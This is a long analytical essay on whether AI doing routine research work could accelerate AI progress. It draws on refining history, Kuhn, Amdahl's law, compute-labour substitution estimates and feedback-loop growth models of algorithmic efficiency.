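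These results support premise 1 better than the pre-training figures do. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two large changes produced 88% of the doublings, whereas in refining, the smaller changes produced most of the gain for every input once capital is adjusted for prices.

Some of the improvement in refining did not come from routine work, though. Enos attributes the improvement to larger plants, advances adopted from other industries, and growing skill in running the process. Larger plants required investment as well as engineering, much as larger training runs require more chips. The advances from other industries depended on other people's research, as did the changes that speed-run entrants took from papers and software libraries.

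Introducing a new process also took plenty of perspiration. Standard Oil of Indiana spent about $200,000 introducing the Burton process, while the companies behind fluid cracking spent more than $30 million. If AI could do this kind of development work, new processes would arrive sooner and old ones would improve faster.

### Did the small gains run out?

If small improvements to a process eventually stop, their share of past gains is weak evidence of how much progress they could produce alone. The refining data do not show whether improvements would have stopped anyway, because they usually ended when a better process arrived. Enos writes that improvements had "virtually ceased" by then, but attributes this to the new process. A company that plans to replace a plant has little reason to keep improving it, even if further gains are possible.

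Labour needs halved about every three and a half years under the Burton process, every 11 years under Tube and Tank and every 13 years under fluid cracking, so improvement appears to have slowed even as new processes were introduced. Fuel savings slowed and then sped up. Fuel use halved in about 10 years under the Burton process, would have taken 33 years to halve at the Tube and Tank rate, and halved in about eight years under fluid cracking. Fluid cracking began with more than twice the fuel needs of the first Houdry plant, which may have left more waste to remove. Each process has only two measurements, which is too few to show whether improvement slowed within it.

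Some limits were part of a process's design. Refiners had to shut down the Burton process every day or so to clean out the vessel. Better cleaning could shorten the stoppages, but eliminating them required equipment that could run continuously.

Fluid cracking shows that a new process can matter more than its first results suggest. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* notes that in 1942 fluid cracking was no more profitable than the processes already in use. Fifty years of improvements realised its potential, though none equalled the original idea of the fluidised bed, in which the catalyst is a powder that moves like a liquid. Someone who compared only the profits in 1942 would have given that idea no credit. Similarly, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much smaller at sizes that took little compute to test than at the sizes companies later reached.

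New processes didn't always depend on a rare insight. Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis each had the idea of continuous cracking in about 1909, and Walter and Roy Cross had a similar one by 1915, but the first commercial plants opened between 1920 and 1922. In this case, at least, developing the idea took longer than coming up with it.

The delay between an idea and its first commercial use averaged 11 years across 11 cracking inventions. In a wider sample of 35 inventions, it ranged from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 for the fluorescent lamp. A shortage of labour was not always the cause. W. W. Odell applied for a patent on the fluidised bed in 1929, but most of the work to turn it into a cracking process took place between 1938 and 1942. By then the major oil companies wanted a catalytic process that did not infringe Houdry's patents. For much of the 13 years before the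 first plant opened, the idea was available but nobody had put a large team on it. More engineers would have shortened the last few years, but shortening the earlier ones would have required someone to see how the idea could be used for cracking, which is part of direction-setting.

Enos also found that almost all the inventors were close to the oil industry but outside the major companies. This fits the Hindsight finding about researchers who left their groups. An organisation that is good at improving its existing technology can still depend on outsiders for major changes.

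### Normal science

The best-known account of this pattern in science is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they measure things more precisely, extend a theory to new cases and resolve small disagreements between theory and observation. They do this within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. Results that do not fit the paradigm can build up until some scientists lose confidence in it, and a new one may then replace it, a change Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

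Normal science resembles Clark's picture of AI research between big ideas, but in Kuhn's account a paradigm sets its direction. Scientists use the paradigm to choose problems worth working on, and it gives them reason to expect solutions. Someone who solves one of these problems may need little research taste, because earlier scientists have in effect supplied it. When a paradigm works well, choosing a direction can therefore seem like a smaller part of science than it is.

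Normal science also helps to bring about revolutions, since precise work exposes the failures of a theory. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted position. Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's laws either, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, the theory that Clark contrasts with building from Lego.

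The same procedure found Neptune but failed to explain Mercury's orbit. Faster calculation and better telescopes would have found Neptune sooner. For Mercury, they would have usefully made the discrepancy more certain and ruled out the extra planet sooner, but they would not have supplied the new theory. Someone also had to decide when to stop looking for a planet and start questioning Newton's theory.

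Kuhn drew mainly on selected episodes from the history of physics, astronomy and chemistry, so his account does not show how often progress requires a new framework. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics, has since compiled a much larger set of more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes. In work published in 2024, Krauss argues that science has been far more cumulative than Kuhn suggested, and that new methods and instruments drive it. Every discovery in the set required sophisticated methods or instruments.

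If Krauss is right, incremental work could lead to more than incremental results. Engineers who gradually improve a microscope can let scientists see something nobody expected, without having a new theory in mind. Routine work on software and measurement might lead to large discoveries in AI in the same way.

The evidence for this is limited because a collection of successful discoveries does not show how many new instruments led to nothing, or how often scientists had a suitable instrument for years before someone asked the right question. A new instrument can also be a major idea itself. The electron microscope, one of the five innovations in TRACES, depended on earlier research into the behaviour of electrons.

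### Can routine work replace new directions?

None of these studies recorded how many hours people spent setting directions, so they offer little support for the claim that it took a single-digit share of their time. They do show that small improvements can produce most of the measured gain once a technology exists, so faster routine work is valuable even if it never leads to a new design.

Incremental work may not be able to replace new directions, even when it is much faster. Suppose refiners in 1922 had improved the Tube and Tank process ten times as fast. They would have made 16 years of improvements in less than two. If there were many more improvements to find, costs would have kept falling rapidly. Otherwise, refiners would have had an excellent process by 1924 and then waited for a different one. Over the long run, the pace would have depended on how soon someone developed the next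 process.

Faster routine work could have brought that date forward too, but only because Eugene Houdry was already working on catalysts. He began studying them after the First World War, first used one to make petrol from heavy oil in 1927, and had a commercial plant in 1936. Quicker experiments and engineering would surely have saved some of those years. Oil companies' work on better Tube and Tank plants made those plants cheaper to run but did not turn them into catalytic crackers. Similarly, AI that does routine research could speed up work on today's models at once, but would bring the next major design closer only if someone had chosen to look for it.

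## How much faster does research go when most of its tasks are automated?

The refiners in that example would have been subject to Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Its formula gives a first estimate of how much automating routine tasks could speed up research.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967, when other engineers hoped to gain speed by linking many processors together. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a machine can do a share s of it k times as fast. That share now takes s/k, while the rest still takes 1 − s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

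speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For example, if AI does 95% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of its former time, so it goes 6.9 times as fast.

| Share of time automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Automated work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI works ten times as fast as people, raising the automated share of research from 90% to 99% makes research less than twice as fast. If the automated work takes no time at all, the same increase makes research ten times as fast. So the better AI gets at routine work, the more the speedup depends on exactly how much work is left for people, which nobody has measured well.

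Automating a small share of research tasks speeds up research only a little, however fast the AI is. Automating half of the work can at most double the speed. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If AI sped up only that 26%, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may well be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but 26% is far below the shares in the table.

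### Steering many projects at once

In the perspiration argument, the speedup can come from running more projects at once rather than finishing each one 20 times sooner. If AI does the rest of the work, the researcher who spends two hours of a forty-hour week on setting direction can start and steer 20 projects a week. AI doesn't have to work faster than a person, as long as the company can run enough copies. Even if each copy took the full 38 hours to do its share of a project, the company would still complete 20 times as many projects per researcher.

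Amdahl's law still limits the speedup to a factor of 20, though, because every project needs its two hours of human work. Moving people to the remaining tasks lets a company reach this limit but doesn't raise it.

In 1988, John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, explained how his team had achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors, far more than Amdahl's law seemed to allow. He argued that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time, such as a simulation with a finer grid, rather than the same problem in less time. The part that only one processor can do, such as loading the program, hardly grows. If a share s of the time on the new machine is spent on work that N processors split between them, a single processor would have taken (1 − s) + sN times as long. With s at 95% and N at 100, the speed-up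 is 95, compared with 16.8 under Amdahl's law. The two formulas are consistent because s is a share of the running time on the new machine in Gustafson's formula, but of the time on a single processor in Amdahl's.

In research, a bigger problem means more routine work for each decision. Anthropic's essay gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Deciding to get rid of those errors would have taken the same time whether they required 80 fixes or 8,000.

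Fixes like these add up, but much of research is a search for one good answer, and extra work on such a search brings quickly shrinking returns. Suppose a team tries out settings at random and the results follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 trials will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical result, and the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations better, so a hundred times as many trials roughly doubles the gain. Gustafson's reply therefore shows that a fixed amount of direction-setting can support far more than 20 times as much work, but it doesn't show that progress would increase by the same factor.

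### The cost of working in parallel

Running 20 projects at once is also worth less than running them one after another, because a researcher who works in sequence can use each result to choose the next project. If all 20 start together, the researcher has to choose them without knowing any of their results. Some will duplicate each other, and the researcher would have skipped others if they had known how the rest would turn out.

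Economists account for duplicated work with an exponent, λ. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, no parallel work is wasted, and 20 times the effort brings 20 times the progress. If λ is 0.75, it brings 9.5 times the progress, and if λ is 0.5, only 4.5 times. With these illustrative values, moderate duplication could eliminate more than half of the gain.

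Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) describes a stricter standard called serial labour acceleration. A company has a fourfold serial acceleration if its AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. That is more useful than having four times as many employees, because each person can learn from one result before starting the next project. Someone who oversees four times as many projects in parallel has quadrupled their output but has not necessarily met this standard. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had met it.

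AI might reduce the loss from duplicated work, because copies of a model can read each other's results within minutes, whereas two human teams may find out only at the end that they have been doing the same thing. But copies of one model may tend to produce the same ideas, which would make duplication worse.

### Checking what AI produces

Amdahl's law assumes that the human part of the job stays the same. Automation can add to that part, because someone has to review the machines' work. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark cite the company's code review bottleneck as a sign of Amdahl's law.

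Anthropic responded by automating some of the reviewing as well. A version of Claude now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran this tool on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. That is impressive, because excellent engineers wrote the code and whatever checks the company had at the time missed those bugs. However, the test covered only bugs that had already been missed, so it doesn't show how often Claude would miss bugs that human reviewers catch. The company would need to know that before it could stop using human reviewers.

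Human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, in coding and other work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff did six hours of work for every hour employees did. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees were also spending time on "meta-work", such as building tools to keep track of their agents.

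This lowers the limit in the earlier example. If a project needs two hours of direction and two of checking, one researcher can steer 10 projects a week instead of 20. With six hours of checking, the number falls to five. In Premise 3, direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, but the limit depends on all the hours people still have to put in, including hours that weren't needed before AI did the work.

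### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one part of a job can't make up for doing less of another, but in research it sometimes can. For example, a team that is unsure which of ten settings is best can think hard about it or try all ten.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed a more general model, in which production consists of many tasks that machines gradually take over. Tadepalli applies it to AI research. The model's results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of one input can't fully make up for a fixed supply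 of the other.

With two inputs, x and y, both set to 1 at today's levels, the formula is:

research effort = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight of the first input. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes x^a · y^(1−a).

Suppose direction-setting (x) has a weight of 5% and routine work (y) makes up the rest. If everyone moves to direction-setting, x rises to 20, and suppose AI supplies unlimited routine work. Research effort then rises 20-fold at σ = 0, which matches Amdahl's law, and 400-fold at σ = 0.5. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which gives a rise of about 2,200-fold, but he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The larger figures require an enormous amount of AI labour. If routine work grows only 100-fold, research effort at σ = 0.5 rises 83-fold instead of 400-fold.

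On this model, Amdahl's limit is too strict if running many trials can partly replace good judgement. That seems realistic for tuning settings, but much less so for deciding whether a whole line of research is a dead end, because thousands of well-run experiments on the wrong question may never show that it is the wrong question.

The model still has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1 and people must do some of the tasks. In work from 2026 on AI and economic growth, Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links" and argues that they can keep growth modest for a long time even if machines become extremely good at everything else.

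Tadepalli illustrates why weak links matter for AI research. Simpler models add all researchers into one total, adjusted for productivity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong for students, it may also be wrong for copies of an AI system that lacks research taste.

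### When labour is plentiful and chips are not

The discussion so far has treated people's time as the only scarce input. Tadepalli's task model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the compute used for experiments. A company can move staff from coding to planning, but reassigning them doesn't give it more chips.

The same formula applies here, with x as labour, both human and AI, and y as experimental compute. The weight a is labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Spending is a reasonable guide to how much each input matters, because a company that got more progress from a dollar of chips than from a dollar of pay would move money to chips until an extra dollar of either produced the same progress. With labour's share at a third, a 1% rise in labour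 raises research effort by about a third of 1%.

The table shows what happens to research effort when the supply of labour grows and the amount of compute stays fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | 20 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.2 | no limit |
| Infinite | 7.3 | no limit |

If compute is fixed, the 20-fold speed-up shrinks to a factor between 1 and 7.3, depending on how easily labour can substitute for compute. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and the rate of progress rises in proportion to research effort, a full 20-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 12 days. With compute fixed, the doubling time would be three months at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and five and a half months at 0.5.

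The result also depends on the weight given to labour. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt with a labour weight of 0.55 and an elasticity of 1. With that weight, 20 times the labour multiplies research effort by 5.2 instead of 2.7.

In practice, companies have been increasing their compute. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's is roughly tripling each year. If experimental compute quadrupled while labour grew 20-fold, research effort would rise 6.8 times at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and 5.5 times at 0.5.

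Growth in compute makes fast progress more likely, but also makes it harder to tell how much of that progress comes from automation. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half if the added compute is counted as a separate cause. Acceleration that depends on buying ever more chips is also not self-sustaining in the sense defined earlier.

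### Estimating how well labour can replace compute

With compute fixed, the speedup from automating routine research ranges from almost nothing, if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is low, to a good deal if it is high. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

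Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company responds by increasing its compute per researcher, the more easily compute can probably substitute for researchers. For each company and year between 2014 and 2024 with usable data, Whitfill and Wu compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the cost of renting chips. From 27 data points, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

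Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, not just a certain number of operations. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation became cheaper. With this change, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

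The same data suggest that 20 times the labour would raise research effort either about fivefold or not at all. One reason to doubt the higher figure is that it assumes only the number of operations matters. If that were true, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below 1. Even the optimistic version therefore does not reliably show that labour and compute are good substitutes.

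But the lower figure is based on weaker data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. In the calculation that counts large experiments, this assumption implies that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. They also estimated many of the wages from job adverts and salary websites, and their staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees.

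Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest a developer could settle the question by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get. This would be expensive, though varying AI labour would cost less than varying the number of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

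### How much compute goes to experiments

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in the previous year went to final training runs, and the other 90% to experiments, including training runs that did not lead directly to a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure along with similar ones for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

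You's estimate implies nine units of experimental compute for every unit of final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one unit of research compute for every three of training. Even if their assumed ratio is wrong, their estimate of the elasticity would still hold if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but it could be wrong if the ratio changed.

The 90% figure also suggests that a developer has little spare compute for many more experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled all of its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only 11% more compute for experiments. It could also have used chips that were serving paying customers, but it would have lost revenue. AI systems that do research need chips to run, too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development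 used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July.

These figures create a problem for Favaro and Clark's remark that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources. If they are right, labour has a small weight in the formula, and automating it adds little to research effort. At a weight of one-tenth, 20 times as much labour raises research effort by 35% if the elasticity is 1 and by 11% if it is 0.5.

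Favaro and Clark's reference to "tools" is a partial answer. AI can write software that gets more out of the chips a company already has, and such gains seem to account for roughly half of the doublings in the GPT-2 speed run. Improving tools is also mostly routine work, so it fits the perspiration argument well.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that progress could accelerate without more chips. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute would slow AI research, because it would limit the number of experiments and because training each new model could take months. But they think researchers could plausibly work around these limits. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and each such improvement lets the same chips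 run more experiments and finish training sooner.

Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute if the experiments can stay at a fixed level of performance, but not if they have to keep up with the largest models. When a new method doubles efficiency, a developer normally uses it to train a better model with the same compute rather than an equally good model with half as much. An experiment at a tenth of that model's size still takes a tenth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu use this point to explain why, in their model, better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments.

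Smaller experiments would help more. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-sized experiment. Many routine improvements can be tested this way. For example, the later refinements to the Transformer help by about the same factor at any size.

Small tests are least reliable for some of the largest gains, such as the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage grew with compute. They can also lead to wrong conclusions, as they did for the 2020 recommendation on model size and data. Running tests at several sizes and projecting the trend, as the K2-Horizon team did with its text mix, reduces the risk but uses more compute. AI could ease the problem by getting better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model, but they assume in their estimates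 that the skill stays constant.

Developers could also waste less computing power. Solar Open's engineers lost 22% of their training speed when they added servers, and recovering all of it would give them 28% more training from the same machines. AI that checks code before an experiment begins could prevent many failed runs. But these savings are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that uses half of a chip's capacity, which even perfect engineering could only make twice as fast.

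The remaining option is to choose better experiments. If one experiment in ten now produces something useful, raising that to one in five helps as much as doubling the number of chips. These gains have no obvious limit until most experiments succeed, but they depend on research taste, and the perspiration argument is supposed to hold without it.

People could supply the taste, since automation frees their time. The researcher in the earlier example has 38 extra hours a week. If the chips are already busy, it would make more sense to run about as many experiments as before and spend the extra hours deciding which ones to run than to take on 19 more projects. A company that did this would gain from automation even with fixed compute. How much it gained would depend on how much better an experienced researcher chooses after forty hours of thought than after two.

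## When does a faster pace compound?

Favaro and Clark conclude that the speed-up from automating routine research also compounds, however large it is at first. "Compounds" could mean three things.

### Three meanings of "compounding"

Compounding could mean steady growth at a higher rate, which a one-time speed-up produces. Algorithmic efficiency already compounds in this sense, because each improvement multiplies the ones before it. If automation cut the doubling time from eight months to four, efficiency would rise 64-fold in two years instead of eightfold.

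A faster pace could also mean a series of speed-ups, as each new AI model is a better research tool than the last. The doubling time might fall from eight months to six and then to four. But each model might be better mainly because the company had bought more chips, hired more people or paid for more data. If those inputs stopped growing, the speed-ups would stop too.

The strongest meaning is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the doubling time keeps falling even if those inputs stay fixed.

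Cunningham and colleagues cite Favaro and Clark's figure for the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, which rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A rise that continues across several models could be evidence of a series of speed-ups, if more code brings more progress. It can't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing quickly at the same time.

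Economists estimate the strength of each step in the feedback loop and calculate whether progress would keep speeding up, because no AI company has tested this by holding its number of chips and staff fixed.

### Why a single boost fades

Most of these calculations start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency:

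improvement per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the current level of efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, as before. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the "fishing-out effect".

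If λ and β are both 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount of efficiency every year, taking it from 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4. The first doubling takes one year, the next takes two and the one after that takes four. To double efficiency every year, the company has to double its staff every year. For other values, when growth is steady, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, and this ratio is called the returns to research.

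Computer chips are the best-known example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But over roughly four decades, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so the returns to research were around 5 doublings of density per doubling of researchers. Tom Davidson's estimates, which he and Eth cite in their Forethought report, are about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general. Each doubling of research effort can therefore bring several doublings of performance even as ideas become much harder to find. Chip progress didn't accelerate without limit because denser chips did not do chip research.

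Diminishing returns also limit what a single boost can achieve. Suppose research effort already triples every year, and automation multiplies it by 20 overnight. With λ and β at 1, progress is at first 20 times as fast as before the boost, but this falls to 2.2 times after six months, 1.5 times after a year and 1.1 times after two years, because researchers soon use up the easier ideas. The lasting gain is a head start of about 2.7 years, the time effort would have taken to grow 20-fold without the boost. If ideas become harder to find at a slower rate, the speed-up takes longer to fade, but the eventual head start is the same.

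So even steady growth at a higher rate needs more than the one-off gain from handing routine work to AI. Unless research has no diminishing returns, research effort has to keep growing faster than it did before.

### The loop from AI to research and back

AI itself could do that. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. With outside inputs fixed, progress accelerates if:

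returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, so the product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that a 1% gain produces after one pass through the loop. If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain produces another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the product is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

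Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute. This means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

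Each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15) for the acceleration to sustain itself. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in a company survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities about 0.56.

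Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and point out that labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the earlier calculation with fixed compute, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still matter a lot if outside inputs keep growing. At a strength of 0.56, each 1% gain in efficiency eventually becomes about 2.3%. If the loop stayed that strong and outside inputs kept growing as before, the doubling time would settle at about 3.3 months instead of 7.6, or about 6 months with the 3% figure. Progress would then compound in the sense of growing steadily at a higher rate, so Favaro and Clark could be right about compounding without any self-sustaining acceleration.

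The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. For example, if the productivity gain went from twofold to fourfold over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Clark co-wrote, says that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

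### The weakest numbers in the calculation

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency and research effort are really growing. This table uses Cunningham and colleagues' formula with other growth rates:

| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
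| 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 0.5 | 31% |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's guess, and the twofold figure is the bottom of Ho's range. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7%, and an actual gain of 9% would already be enough. The ninefold figure illustrates what might happen as AI agents do more research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the number of staff.

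Several other inputs are weak:

- Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The fourfold figure is staff members' own estimate, and it comes from a document about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.
- Companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. The growth of research effort should be an average weighted by those shares.
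- The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as more training compute does. If many algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, this may be wrong when compute is fixed.
- The estimate of returns to research assumes steady growth, which would no longer hold if AI were already speeding up progress.

A trial could fill the biggest gap in the evidence. A company could give some teams a newer model and others an older one, keep their staff and chips the same, and compare how much research they complete.

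### When AI improves only part of the system

So far the calculation treats algorithmic efficiency as a single quantity that AI can help improve. Cunningham and colleagues also have a model closer to the perspiration argument. They divide efficiency into two components and let AI improve only one.

Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute to build. Half of that compute depends on things AI can improve through routine work, such as how efficiently the software uses the chips. The other half depends on the basic design, which only people can improve. If AI makes its half 10 times as efficient, the total falls to 50 + 5 = 55 units, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. If AI makes its half 100 times as efficient, the overall gain is 1.98-fold. Even if the half AI can improve needed no compute at all, the overall gain would be only 2-fold.

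The arithmetic of Amdahl's law also applies to efficiency itself, but the consequence is worse. Research limited to twice its old speed can continue at that pace indefinitely, whereas if efficiency is limited to twice its old level, progress stops there unless people improve the other half.

This also weakens the feedback loop. At the start, a 1% improvement in AI's half raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a tenfold improvement in that half, another 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%, and after a hundredfold improvement, by 0.01%. Suppose the loop would have a strength of 4 if AI could improve everything, and that acceleration sustains itself only above a strength of 1. If AI can't reduce half of the cost, the strength starts at 2, which is still enough. Once AI has made its half 10 times as efficient, the strength has fallen to 0.36, too low to sustain the acceleration.

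Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They keep the human half fixed to isolate AI's effect, but in a real company people would keep working on it. The table shows what happens if people halve the cost of their part every year while AI makes its part 10 times cheaper:

| Year | Cost of the part people improve | Cost of the part AI improves | Total | Efficiency gain over the year |
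|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 3.3-fold |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.05 | 6.3 | 2.1-fold |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.005 | 3.1 | 2.0-fold |

If people had been halving the cost of both parts each year before AI, the company would have been gaining twofold a year. With AI, it gains 3.3-fold in the first year but is back to twofold by the fourth. Someone who measured only the first year would have seen a large, real acceleration.

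Premise 4 of the perspiration argument partly solves this problem, because people can spend the time they save on the basic design. In the long run, overall progress is as fast as progress on the part people do. If a researcher with forty hours a week for new directions improves that part much faster than one with two hours, the gain could be large. But it would still be a one-time gain, and diminishing returns would shrink it just as they would shrink the gain from the 20-fold jump in effort.

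A spurt can also end because the component AI is improving has little room left to improve, like the low-level program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as testing a new network design.

When METR gave AI agents the GPT-2 speed run in 2026, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further gains. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run, and later models may keep finding improvements for longer.

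### When one kind of improvement can make up for another

The ceiling in the two-part example exists because the two costs add up and the company can't avoid either of them. Other improvements multiply. Eth and Davidson give the example of training methods and post-training in their Forethought report: a better way to train a model and a better way to use tools each add to the benefit of the other. Suppose overall efficiency is the square root of the two components multiplied together, so that each has equal weight:

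| AI improves its component | If the costs add up | If the gains multiply |
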